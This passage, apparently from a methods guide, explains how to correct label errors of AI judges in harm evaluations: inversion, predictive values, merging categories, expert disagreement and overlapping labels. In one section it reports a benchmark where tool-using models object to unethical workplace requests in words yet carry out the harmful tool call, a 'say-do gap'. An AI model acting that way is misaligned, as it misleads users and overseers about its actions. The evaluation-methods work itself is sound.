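With inversion, the estimated sum of the hate and harassment rates has a smaller standard error than either estimate alone. The standard error of the sum would be 2.59 points if the errors in the two estimates were independent. It is 1.40 points because the errors have a correlation of −0.72, so when the estimate for hate is too high, the estimate for harassment is usually too low.

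The earlier example with nine validated hateful outputs shows where this correlation comes from. Changing two labels made the estimated hate column more like the harassment column, so inverting the matrix attributed more of the target set's harassment labels to hate. The estimated hate and harassment shares nearly swapped, but their sum changed only from 8.0% to 7.9%.

Inversion also estimates the sum more precisely than the experts' labels alone do, but each part less precisely. An evaluator who has to use inversion can therefore report the 8% sum with some confidence, but can't tell which of the two harms is more common, because the standard error of their difference is too large, at 3.38 points.

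### The predictive-value method borrows the old split

The predictive-value method has much smaller errors here because it takes the mix of harassment and hate under each label from the validation set. If the two columns of M were identical, the ratio of harassment to hate under every label would be 5 to 3, the same as in the whole validation set. The method would then split the combined total for the two categories 5 to 3 in any target set.

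The judge in the running example does provide some information about the split between harassment and hate, but the estimate still depends heavily on the old split. If a new system had the proportions reversed, with 3% harassment and 5% hate and everything else unchanged, applying the old B would give 4.7% harassment and 3.4% hate. The sum, 8.1%, is close to the true 8%, but the estimates put the two harms in the wrong order.

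Inversion would be right on average, but with M estimated from the first system's 300 outputs, its hate estimate would typically be off by 1.9 points, compared with 1.8 for the predictive-value method. Only inversion's standard error would reflect how far off its estimate is likely to be.

Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026), in *Lumen-bench*, applied the predictive-value method to two neighbouring categories of harm. They asked 30 models that could use software tools to carry out unethical workplace requests. The judge, o4-mini, sorted the responses with substantive tool calls into four categories. In "comply", the model carries out the harmful action. In a "say-do gap", it refuses or objects in words but makes the harmful call anyway. In "redirect", it uses the tool to report or warn about the request, and "ambiguous" covers the rest. One author labelled 83 responses, which the team had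 sampled by the judge's label:

| Author's label | Judge: comply | Judge: say-do gap | Judge: redirect | Judge: ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 19 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Say-do gap | 2 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Redirect | 2 | 1 | 25 | 6 |
| Ambiguous | 1 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Judge's share of all 16,822 responses | 86.2% | 8.6% | 4.1% | 1.2% |

The correction raises the say-do gap rate from 8.6% to 12.9%, with a 95% interval from 4.9% to 24.1%. More than half of the corrected rate comes from the two say-do gaps that the judge labelled "comply", because that label covers 86% of the responses. The judge correctly labelled 14 of the 16 say-do gaps in the sample, but only about 44% after weighting for how the team drew it.

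Adding the two harmful categories together doesn't remove the uncertainty. The judge reported a total of 94.8%, while the corrected total is 82.5%, with an interval from 69.4% to 92.9%. Most of the reduction comes from three responses that the judge labelled "comply" but one author considered harmless or unclear. These are errors between harmful and harmless, so they remain after the harmful categories are merged. Bonás and colleagues call the figures sensitivity estimates because they rely on the assumption that this author's judgments of Portuguese responses also apply to the other four languages.

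### When does merging categories help?

If the split between the two categories is too uncertain to report, an evaluator can merge them. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rarely used categories before correcting, but the rarest ones aren't always the best to merge. In the running example, the rarest are hate and violence, and inversion estimates their combined rate of 5% with a standard error of 1.86 points, larger than the 1.66 points for hate alone. The judge seldom confuses the two, so their errors hardly cancel. Merging harassment and hate gives a standard error of 1.40 points on a combined rate of 8%.

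Merging categories removes few errors when most of the confusion is with other categories, as two published matrices show. Korn merged the two small "uncertain" answer categories into larger ones, which removed only six of the judge's 52 disagreements with the human labels. For the Arabic classifier, merging harm to others with self-harm would remove 28 of its 84 errors on harm to others. The classifier labelled most of the other 56 as bullying, fraud or harassment, about 18 each.

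The evaluator can merge the two categories before or after the correction. With the predictive-value method, the order makes no difference, because adding two rows of B gives the same total as adding the two estimates. The order can matter with inversion, because merging first replaces two columns of M with their average, weighted by how common the two categories are in the validation set.

In the running example, the judge labels 10% of harassment and 5% of hate as no harm. If harassment and hate are merged in a set with 5% harassment and 3% hate, the judge labels 8.1% of the merged category as no harm. In a target set where all of the 8% is hate, that rate would be 5%. A merged matrix is therefore valid for a different mix only if, for each category outside the merge, the judge mislabels harassment and hate as that category at the same rate. This condition holds for violence, because the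 judge labels 5% of each as violence.

The resulting bias is small in this example, with the merged estimate between 2% too low and 4% too high depending on the mix of harassment and hate. It would be larger if the judge labelled 40% of hate as harmless but only 5% of harassment. A merged matrix from a validation set with harassment and hate in the ratio 5 to 3 would then underestimate the total by about 11% for a system where the ratio is 3 to 5.

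Merging categories first gains little precision in return. With 300 random outputs, the standard error of the sum is 1.39 points if the evaluator merges before inverting and 1.40 if they merge afterwards. It is usually better to correct all the categories, add up the results, and only then remove any negative shares. Estimates of 11% harassment and −3% hate add up to 8%, whereas setting the negative share to zero first would give 11%.

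If two categories have almost identical columns in the misclassification matrix, merging them before correction is safer than correcting them separately and adding the results. The separately corrected shares can be wrong by tens of percentage points in opposite directions, and chance differences between the estimated columns prevent these errors from cancelling completely in the sum.

Merging also discards information that someone may need. If hate falls from 3% to 1% while harassment rises from 5% to 7%, the merged share stays at 8%. For Bonás and colleagues, merging the two harmful categories would hide the say-do gap they set out to measure. An evaluator can instead report both the sum and the split, each with its own interval, which will be much wider for the split. Readers can then see that the split is too uncertain to settle, and they won't mistake a missing split for evidence that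 the two harms are equally common.

### Do experts agree on the boundary?

A judge may confuse neighbouring categories because it is a poor judge or because the categories have no clear boundary. Comparing the judge's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other helps distinguish these causes. Two studies measured both kinds of agreement with Cohen's kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

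*MUSE* (2026), a platform for safety tests with text, images and other media, distinguishes full from partial compliance with a harmful request. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, studied compositional collapse, a failure in mathematical reasoning in which a model notices an important part of a problem and then drops or misuses it. Native speakers of 11 languages checked the judge's work, and a second native speaker of each language reviewed most of the same cases.

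| Boundary | Between humans | Between judge and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance or not | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Full or partial compliance, or refusal | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Collapse or not, judge's original prompt | 0.66 | at most 0.09 |
| Collapse or not, judge given the human instructions | 0.66 | 0.64 |

In *MUSE*, the judge agrees with people about full compliance as well as people agree with each other, so a better judge might not help much. But the human comparison covers only 50 responses, so its kappa could easily be off by 0.1. Merging full and partial compliance raises the agreement between humans but not the judge's agreement with them. The judge also overuses the full-compliance label, since its precision of 0.58 and recall of 0.94 imply that it applied the label 62% more often than people did.

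Beesetty found, by contrast, that people could recognize collapse fairly consistently, but the judge's labels had almost no relation to theirs. With two categories, kappa is zero exactly when a + b = 1, so inversion would have been close to useless. When the same judge, Claude Sonnet 5, was given the human reviewers' instructions, its kappa rose nearly to the human level. Rewriting a prompt takes far less work than validating thousands more outputs, so an evaluator should try it before merging categories. The comparison leaves out the cases that the second reviewers marked as unclear, which makes the categories look somewhat easier to tell apart than they are.

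Some of the apparent confusion came from faulty translations. In Beesetty's review sample, the judge reported collapse 1.81 times as often as the first reviewers did, but only 1.17 times as often when one round of two problems was excluded. The Bengali and Chinese translations of those problems lacked a necessary clause, so the models were solving different problems from the ones the reference answers were written for. Reading the outputs in the largest error cell can uncover such faults, which no matrix correction would repair.

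Experts often disagree even with fewer categories. For *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three software engineers sorted 536 failed runs of AI-agent teams into four categories derived from MAST's 14. Their kappa for the main category was 0.62. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), two researchers judged whether all, some or none of the AI-assigned harm labels on each of 60 Reddit posts were correct. They agreed on 72% of the posts, even though both could see the AI's labels.

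### Which split should count as true?

If experts disagree about many outputs, the true split depends on the rule that turns their opinions into labels. Suppose 400 of the running example's 10,000 outputs are clearly harassment, 200 are clearly hate, and another 200 insult a person partly because of their religion. The true hate share is 4% if hate takes precedence, 2% if harassment does, and 3%, the figure used so far, if the borderline outputs are divided equally. More expert labels would reduce the statistical error around each figure but wouldn't show which is right.

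The rule for choosing between categories can be hidden in software. Beesetty's original program checked the judge's evidence for each type of failure in a fixed order and assigned the first match. Half of the 1,546 failures had evidence for more than one category, and with the same evidence, collapse's share ranged from 26% to 76% depending on the order. Running the program with every possible order takes little effort and shows how much a result depends on that choice.

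One way to settle disagreements is adjudication, in which a senior expert or a panel decides the disputed cases. Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues (2026) used it in *IFRS Compliance Verification* to label whether financial statements meet accounting rules. Three junior analysts labelled 161 items on which language models had disagreed, and were unanimous on 81. Two senior specialists reviewed the other 80 and left two unresolved, which the team excluded from the data.

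Adjudication makes labels more consistent, but the corrected shares reflect the adjudicators' view of the boundary. In *Repair or Resample?*, a fourth annotator could overrule the first three, and the final set of categories differed from the first three annotators' combined labels in 21% of the runs. Excluding two unresolved cases from nearly 9,000 human labels is harmless. But if experts dropped all 200 borderline outputs in the example, M would describe only the clear cases, and the correction would treat the borderline outputs in the target set as if they were clear.

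Most validation sets are too large for several experts to read every item. Akasukpe and colleagues gave each junior analyst a separate batch of about 3,000 items, with only a small overlap. If one analyst interprets a category more broadly than the others, their batch will have different error rates. Assigning outputs to experts at random prevents these differences from being concentrated in a particular model or time period.

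Clearer definitions can prevent some disputes. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) criticizes a failure taxonomy, TRAIL, for listing both "goal deviation" and "instruction non-compliance". Annotators had applied both to the same step, in which a model skipped a planned search and answered from memory. The evaluator could write a rule for which label takes precedence, or drop one label from the taxonomy. For harassment and hate, the rule might be that any insult based on a protected characteristic counts as hate. Experts and the judge need to follow the same rule, and the evaluator has to estimate M again after changing it. Earlier results also need relabelling, or the effect of the new definition will look like a change in the system's behaviour.

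The third option is to keep the disagreement and report the distribution of the experts' votes. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, used 2,974 online comments that people had labelled as hate speech, not hate speech or unclear. The most common vote was hate speech for 754 comments and unclear for 187, with ties broken at random. The hate speech share is 25% if the unclear comments count as not hate speech and 32% if they count as hate speech. Reporting "unclear" as a separate category lets readers see that range.

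Averaging votes and taking a majority can give different results. Suppose 60% of experts would call each of the 200 borderline outputs hate. Averaging the votes counts them as 120 hateful outputs, for a total hate share of 3.2%. Majority votes by panels of three would give 3.3%, and votes by very large panels would give 4.0%, because a large panel would almost always label them hate. Wang and Li likewise treat a single vote and the most common of five votes as different targets in their simulations.

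The average also takes fewer labels to estimate. If one randomly chosen expert labels each validated output, the proportion of hate labels is an unbiased estimate of the average vote, so no output needs a second reading. The predictive-value method works as before, except that each column of B now gives the average votes for outputs with that judge label. A second expert's label on some outputs is still useful for measuring how much the experts disagree.

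A judge can also report a probability for each category instead of a single label. Wang and Li tested this with three models. For both datasets with repeated human labels, the probabilities were closer to the distribution of human votes than the single labels were. They then used the models' answers, corrected with a sample of human labels, to estimate how category shares differed between groups of texts, such as comments from different platforms. With a form of the difference estimator, probabilities reduced the error by 3 to 21% compared with single labels. A second correction, which first learned from the human labels how to use the models' answers, gained only 0.6 to 4% from probabilities. It improved 105 of 108 estimates, and the three exceptions all concerned the "unclear" category.

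## Can each category be corrected separately, and what if an output has several labels?

Correcting each category separately with the two-category formula works only if the mix of the other categories stays about the same. When outputs can have several labels, the result also depends on which harms occur together. In both cases, the safest remedy is to have experts label a sample of the target outputs for every category.

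### One category against the rest

Correcting each category separately is a shortcut that avoids estimating the full misclassification matrix. To correct the harassment rate, the evaluator merges all the other categories into "the rest" and estimates only the judge's sensitivity for harassment and its false-positive rate on the rest. With 13 categories, the evaluator estimates 26 rates instead of 156, each from more validated outputs.

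The false-positive rate of category i against the rest is

f_i = Σ_{j≠i} M_ij t_j / (1 − t_i),

which is an average over the other categories, weighted by how common they are. In the running example, the judge labels 2% of harmless outputs, 25% of hateful outputs and 10% of violent outputs as harassment. The first model's outputs are mostly harmless, so the average is (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.03 + 0.10 × 0.02) / 0.95, or 2.9%.

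For the second model, with 12% hate, the judge treats each category as before, but there is now four times as much hate for it to mistake for harassment, so the false-positive rate rises to 5.2%. An evaluator who still uses the first model's 2.9%, with the sensitivity of 70%, gets

(0.084 − 0.029) / (0.70 − 0.029) = 8.2%

harassment, when the truth is 5%. The raw share was 8.4%, so the correction removes almost none of the error. A larger validation set from the first model wouldn't help, because 2.9% is the right rate for that model. In general, the estimate is off by

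(f_new − f_old)(1 − t_i) / (s_i − f_old),

where s_i is the sensitivity. Here that is 3.2 percentage points.

The table applies the shortcut to all four categories of the second model:

| | No harm | Harassment | Hate | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True shares | 80.0% | 5.0% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Raw shares | 78.2% | 8.4% | 9.5% | 3.9% |
| Corrected separately | 79.7% | 8.2% | 12.2% | 3.5% |
| Corrected separately, then rescaled | 76.9% | 7.9% | 11.8% | 3.4% |

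Inverting the full matrix would recover all four true shares. The separate corrections add up to about 103.5%, because the formula doesn't constrain them to sum to 100%. A total far from 100% is a warning that the mix has changed. Rescaling the estimates to sum to 100% hides this warning, and here it also makes the estimate for the "no harm" category less accurate, since that estimate was already nearly right.

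Correcting each category against the rest also does poorly on real data. In the comparison on 28 text categories described earlier, Bunse found that this shortcut had an average error of 2.62 percentage points, worse than matrix inversion and slightly worse than no correction. The average relative error, which gives more weight to rare categories, rose from 255% without correction to 415%. Bunse attributes some of the poor performance to clipping and rescaling.

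Schumacher, Strohmaier and Lemmerich (2025), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods*, tested 24 ways of estimating category shares on 40 datasets. With more than two categories, applying a two-category method to each category separately was not competitive, even for methods that were among the best with two. The leading methods all handled several categories at once.

### When is the shortcut safe?

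*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains that the two-category correction allows the shares of the two classes to change but requires the makeup of each class to stay the same. "The rest" is a mixture of the other categories, so its makeup changes when their relative sizes change. The shortcut is safe if those relative sizes stay the same. For example, if harassment doubles from 5% to 10% and all the other categories shrink proportionally, the false-positive rate stays at 2.9%.

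The shortcut is also safe if the judge mislabels every other category as this one at about the same rate, because the mix of other categories then makes little difference. The no-harm category nearly meets this condition in the example. The judge labels between 5% and 10% of each harm as harmless, and the shortcut estimates the no-harm share at 79.7% instead of 80%. An evaluator can therefore often correct the total harm rate with the two-category formula, even if correcting the split among the harms requires the full matrix.

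With a random sample of the target set, the evaluator can safely use predictive values for one category at a time, combining all other labels into one. This loses very little precision in the running example, but the separate estimates may not add up to 1.

A second judge can show that the shortcut has failed, without new expert labels. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) points out that, if only the class shares have changed, every usable classifier should give the same corrected result apart from sampling error. A second judge that seldom confused hate with harassment would put the second model's harassment share near 5%, and the difference from 8.2% would show that something besides the class shares had changed.

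### What is the target when labels overlap?

So far, every output has had exactly one label, but many judges can return several. Llama Guard labels an output safe or unsafe, then lists the categories violated. The small classifier by da Cruz Filho and colleagues scores each of its seven categories separately and reports every category whose score passes a threshold, 0.5 by default. Evaluators can also ask a language model one yes/no question per category. "No harm" then means an empty list, or a "no" to every question.

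Suppose 3% of a system's outputs contain only harassment, 2% only violence, and 1% both, such as threats against a named person. The evaluator could want either of two things:

- the rate of each harm, which is 4% for harassment and 3% for violence
- the share of each combination, which is 3%, 2% and 1%, with 94% harmless

Each category's rate is the sum of the rates of the label combinations that include it, but the category rates alone don't determine how common each combination is. If 4% of outputs contain harassment and 3% contain violence, anywhere from 4% to 7% could contain at least one of the two, depending on the overlap. Moreo, Francisco and Sebastiani (2022) note in *Multi-Label Quantification* that the rates of overlapping categories need not sum to 1, and that some sets of rates are impossible. For example, if every output in one category also belongs to exactly one of two others,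 the first category's rate can't exceed the sum of the other two rates.

Correcting each category separately can produce rates that are impossible in combination. *AuAu* uses a judge to decide whether a response expresses each of three authoritarian attitudes: aggression, submission and conventionalism. It corrects the rate of each attitude with the two-category formula, and also reports a corrected rate for responses that express at least one. For Grok 4.1 Fast, the three rates are 2.8%, 7.5% and 0.8%, which add up to 11.1%, while the rate for at least one is 7.7%, as expected if some responses express several attitudes. For Gemini 3 Flash, however, the rate for submission is 2.4% and the rate for at least one attitude is 2.2%, which is impossible for any real set of responses. This discrepancy is small compared with the uncertainty (the 95% interval for submission runs from 0.7% to 8.9%).

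### When the judge reports only the first of two harms

The false-positive rate depends on the mix of other categories even when each output has only one label. When outputs can have several labels, sensitivity also depends on that mix, because a judge may, for example, recognize violence less often when it occurs together with another harm.

Suppose the judge makes only one kind of mistake. When an output contains both harassment and violence, it reports harassment and stops. The table compares two versions of a system, each with 10,000 outputs:

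| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment only | 300 | 100 |
| Violence only | 200 | 200 |
| Both | 100 | 300 |
| Outputs labelled harassment | 400 | 400 |
| Outputs labelled violence | 200 | 200 |
| True violence rate | 3% | 5% |
| Violence rate with the first version's correction | 3% | 3% |

In the first version, the judge reports 200 of the 300 violent outputs, a sensitivity of 67%. Dividing the raw rate of 2% by 0.67 gives the true 3%. In the second version, the sensitivity is only 40%, although the judge treats each kind of output as before. Dividing by 0.67 still gives 3%, so the developer misses a large increase in violence.

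A matrix over combinations wouldn't solve this. The judge gives the same label to outputs with harassment only and to outputs with both harms, so the two columns are identical and the matrix has no inverse. The judge's labels alone can't distinguish the two versions, but experts can by reading outputs from the new one. They would find violence in 75% of the outputs labelled harassment, so the violence rate is 0.75 × 4% + 1.00 × 2% = 5%. Checking 100 of those outputs would give this rate a standard error of less than 0.2 percentage points.

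Assuming that the judge's errors on different labels are independent can also make the corrected estimate less accurate than the uncorrected one. In the first version, a judge with a sensitivity of 67% for violence and independent errors would report both harms for about two thirds of the outputs that contain both. This judge never reports both, so the corrected estimate for outputs with both harms is zero. The estimated share of outputs with some harm is then 4% + 3% = 7%, while the true share is 6%, which is also the judge's uncorrected figure.

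### Do language models predict labels one at a time?

Some language models behave a little like this judge. In *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025) gave ten examples to Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and asked each model to list, for instance, the emotions in a tweet or the moral values in a text. They examined the probabilities the model assigned to all the labels each time it wrote one.

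The larger and fine-tuned models usually put nearly all the probability on a single label, then did the same for the next label. The second most probable label at the first step was often not the one the model chose next. On the tweets, this happened in 48 to 69% of cases, depending on the model. The probabilities also gave little indication of whether the model was about to stop adding labels. Ma and colleagues conclude that the models choose labels one at a time, without weighing them all together. The second label was also less accurate than the first.

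If AI judges work in the same way, their errors on different labels are not independent. Whether a judge reports violence could depend on whether it has already written "harassment", and its sensitivity for a harm would be lower when that harm tends to come second. The judge's probabilities when it writes its first label would also be poor confidence scores for the remaining categories.

The proportion of outputs given several labels roughly followed the proportion of prompt examples with several labels. A judge prompt with only single-label examples could therefore make secondary harms look rare. An evaluator who changes the examples needs to re-estimate the error rates, even if the category definitions stay the same.

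The study covers only one family of older models and does not test a harm taxonomy. A newer model that reasons first may consider every category before answering. Evaluators can check their own judge by comparing its sensitivity for a harm when that harm occurs alone and when it occurs with another. If the two rates differ clearly, a single sensitivity for that harm will not carry over to a system that produces different combinations of harms.

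Asking a separate question about each category prevents one answer from influencing the next, but it doesn't consistently improve accuracy. When Ma and colleagues asked the 70-billion-parameter model about each label separately, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.39 to 0.43 on one dataset and fell from 0.59 to 0.51 on another. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) compared separate questions with a single structured answer for 24 emotional and related qualities of Polish texts. After fine-tuning, the two formats gave similar results overall but differed widely on some labels. For "surprising", separate questions raised the F1 score of Gemma 3 1B from 0.19 to 0.31 but lowered that of PLLuM 8B from 0.76 to 0.66. The reference labels came from another model's structured answers, which may have favoured that format.

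Separate questions don't guarantee independent errors either. Suppose a judge detects each of two harms 70% of the time in outputs that contain both. If its errors are independent, it finds at least one harm in 91% of those outputs. But if coded language hides both harms in the same outputs, the judge finds at least one in only 70%. Separate scores have the same limitation. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues trained their classifier on labels from Llama Guard 3, so it may have learned to omit second harms if Llama Guard tends to omit them.

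### How many error rates does each method need?

With k harms, there are 2^k possible combinations, including the empty one, so a full misclassification matrix has 2^k(2^k − 1) free error rates. Four harms have 16 combinations and 240 error rates, and 12 harms have 4,096 combinations and nearly 16.8 million error rates. The table compares the full matrix with the alternatives, assuming for two of the methods that 8 combinations occur with four harms and 30 with 12, among both the true labels and the judge's labels.

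| Method | Rates for 4 harms | Rates for 12 harms | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate 2×2 tables | 8 | 24 | Error rates change with the other harms |
| Matrix over all combinations | 240 | 16,773,120 | Nearly every cell is empty |
| Matrix over combinations that occur | 56 | 870 | New combinations have no column |
| Main harm only | 20 | 156 | Secondary harms disappear |
| Predictive values for each label set | 32 | 360 | Needs a sample of the target set |

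Limiting the matrix to combinations that occur greatly reduces the number of error rates, but often leaves too many to estimate. Moreo and colleagues list 15 datasets with overlapping categories. In one of them, Yeast, only 198 of the 16,384 possible combinations of 14 categories occur, but a matrix for those 198 still has 39,006 error rates. If the target set contains a combination that the validation set lacks, inverting the matrix also attributes those outputs to other combinations.

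Moreo and colleagues reduce the number further by grouping categories that often occur together and considering combinations only within each group. Three groups of four would divide 12 harms into 48 combinations, with 720 error rates. But this partly brings back the problem with "the rest". Each group's empty combination includes both harmless outputs and outputs that have only harms from other groups, so its error rates can change with the mix of these outputs. Harms that the judge confuses with one another should therefore also be in the same group.

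They also propose a method that doesn't use label combinations. It draws many samples with different mixes of labels from labelled data, then fits a regression that predicts all the true rates from all the estimated ones. A high estimate for hate can then lower the corrected estimate for harassment. In their experiments, methods that used the relationships between categories clearly outperformed separate corrections. However, most of their datasets had more than 1,000 training examples. A few hundred validated outputs with rare harms would provide little data for fitting the regression.

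Counting only the main harm gives each output a single label, so all the earlier methods apply, but it changes what is being estimated. If harassment takes precedence over violence, the violence share in the example is 2% in both versions of the system, so even a perfect correction would not show the increase in violence. If violence takes precedence, the violence share does increase, but the judge's sensitivity for violence still falls from 67% to 40%.

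The predictive-value method handles overlapping labels most easily. The evaluator treats each set of labels that the judge returns, such as "harassment and hate", as one label S, and experts record every harm in a sample of the outputs with that label. The rate of harm i is

t_i = Σ_S P(i | S) r_S,

where r_S is the share of target outputs with label set S, and P(i | S) is the proportion of those that truly contain harm i. These proportions can add up to more than 1, since an output can contain several harms.

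The evaluator can give each validated output a weight of r_S / m_S, where m_S is the number of validated outputs with label set S, and add up the weights of the outputs that have the property of interest. The same weights give the rate of harassment, of harassment together with violence, or of any harm. These rates are always consistent with each other because they all come from the same weighted collection of real outputs. If the judge rarely returns a label set, the evaluator can merge it with similar ones before sampling. Merging reduces precision somewhat but adds no bias, as long as experts read a random sample of the merged group.

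Experts need to look for harms the judge missed. If they only check the labels it reported, the judge in the example will appear perfect, since all of those labels are correct. Hiding the judge's labels from the experts also avoids influencing them, but labeling then takes longer. When Langner and colleagues had two annotators label texts without seeing the model's answers, agreement fell slightly and the work took about 50% longer than correcting those answers.
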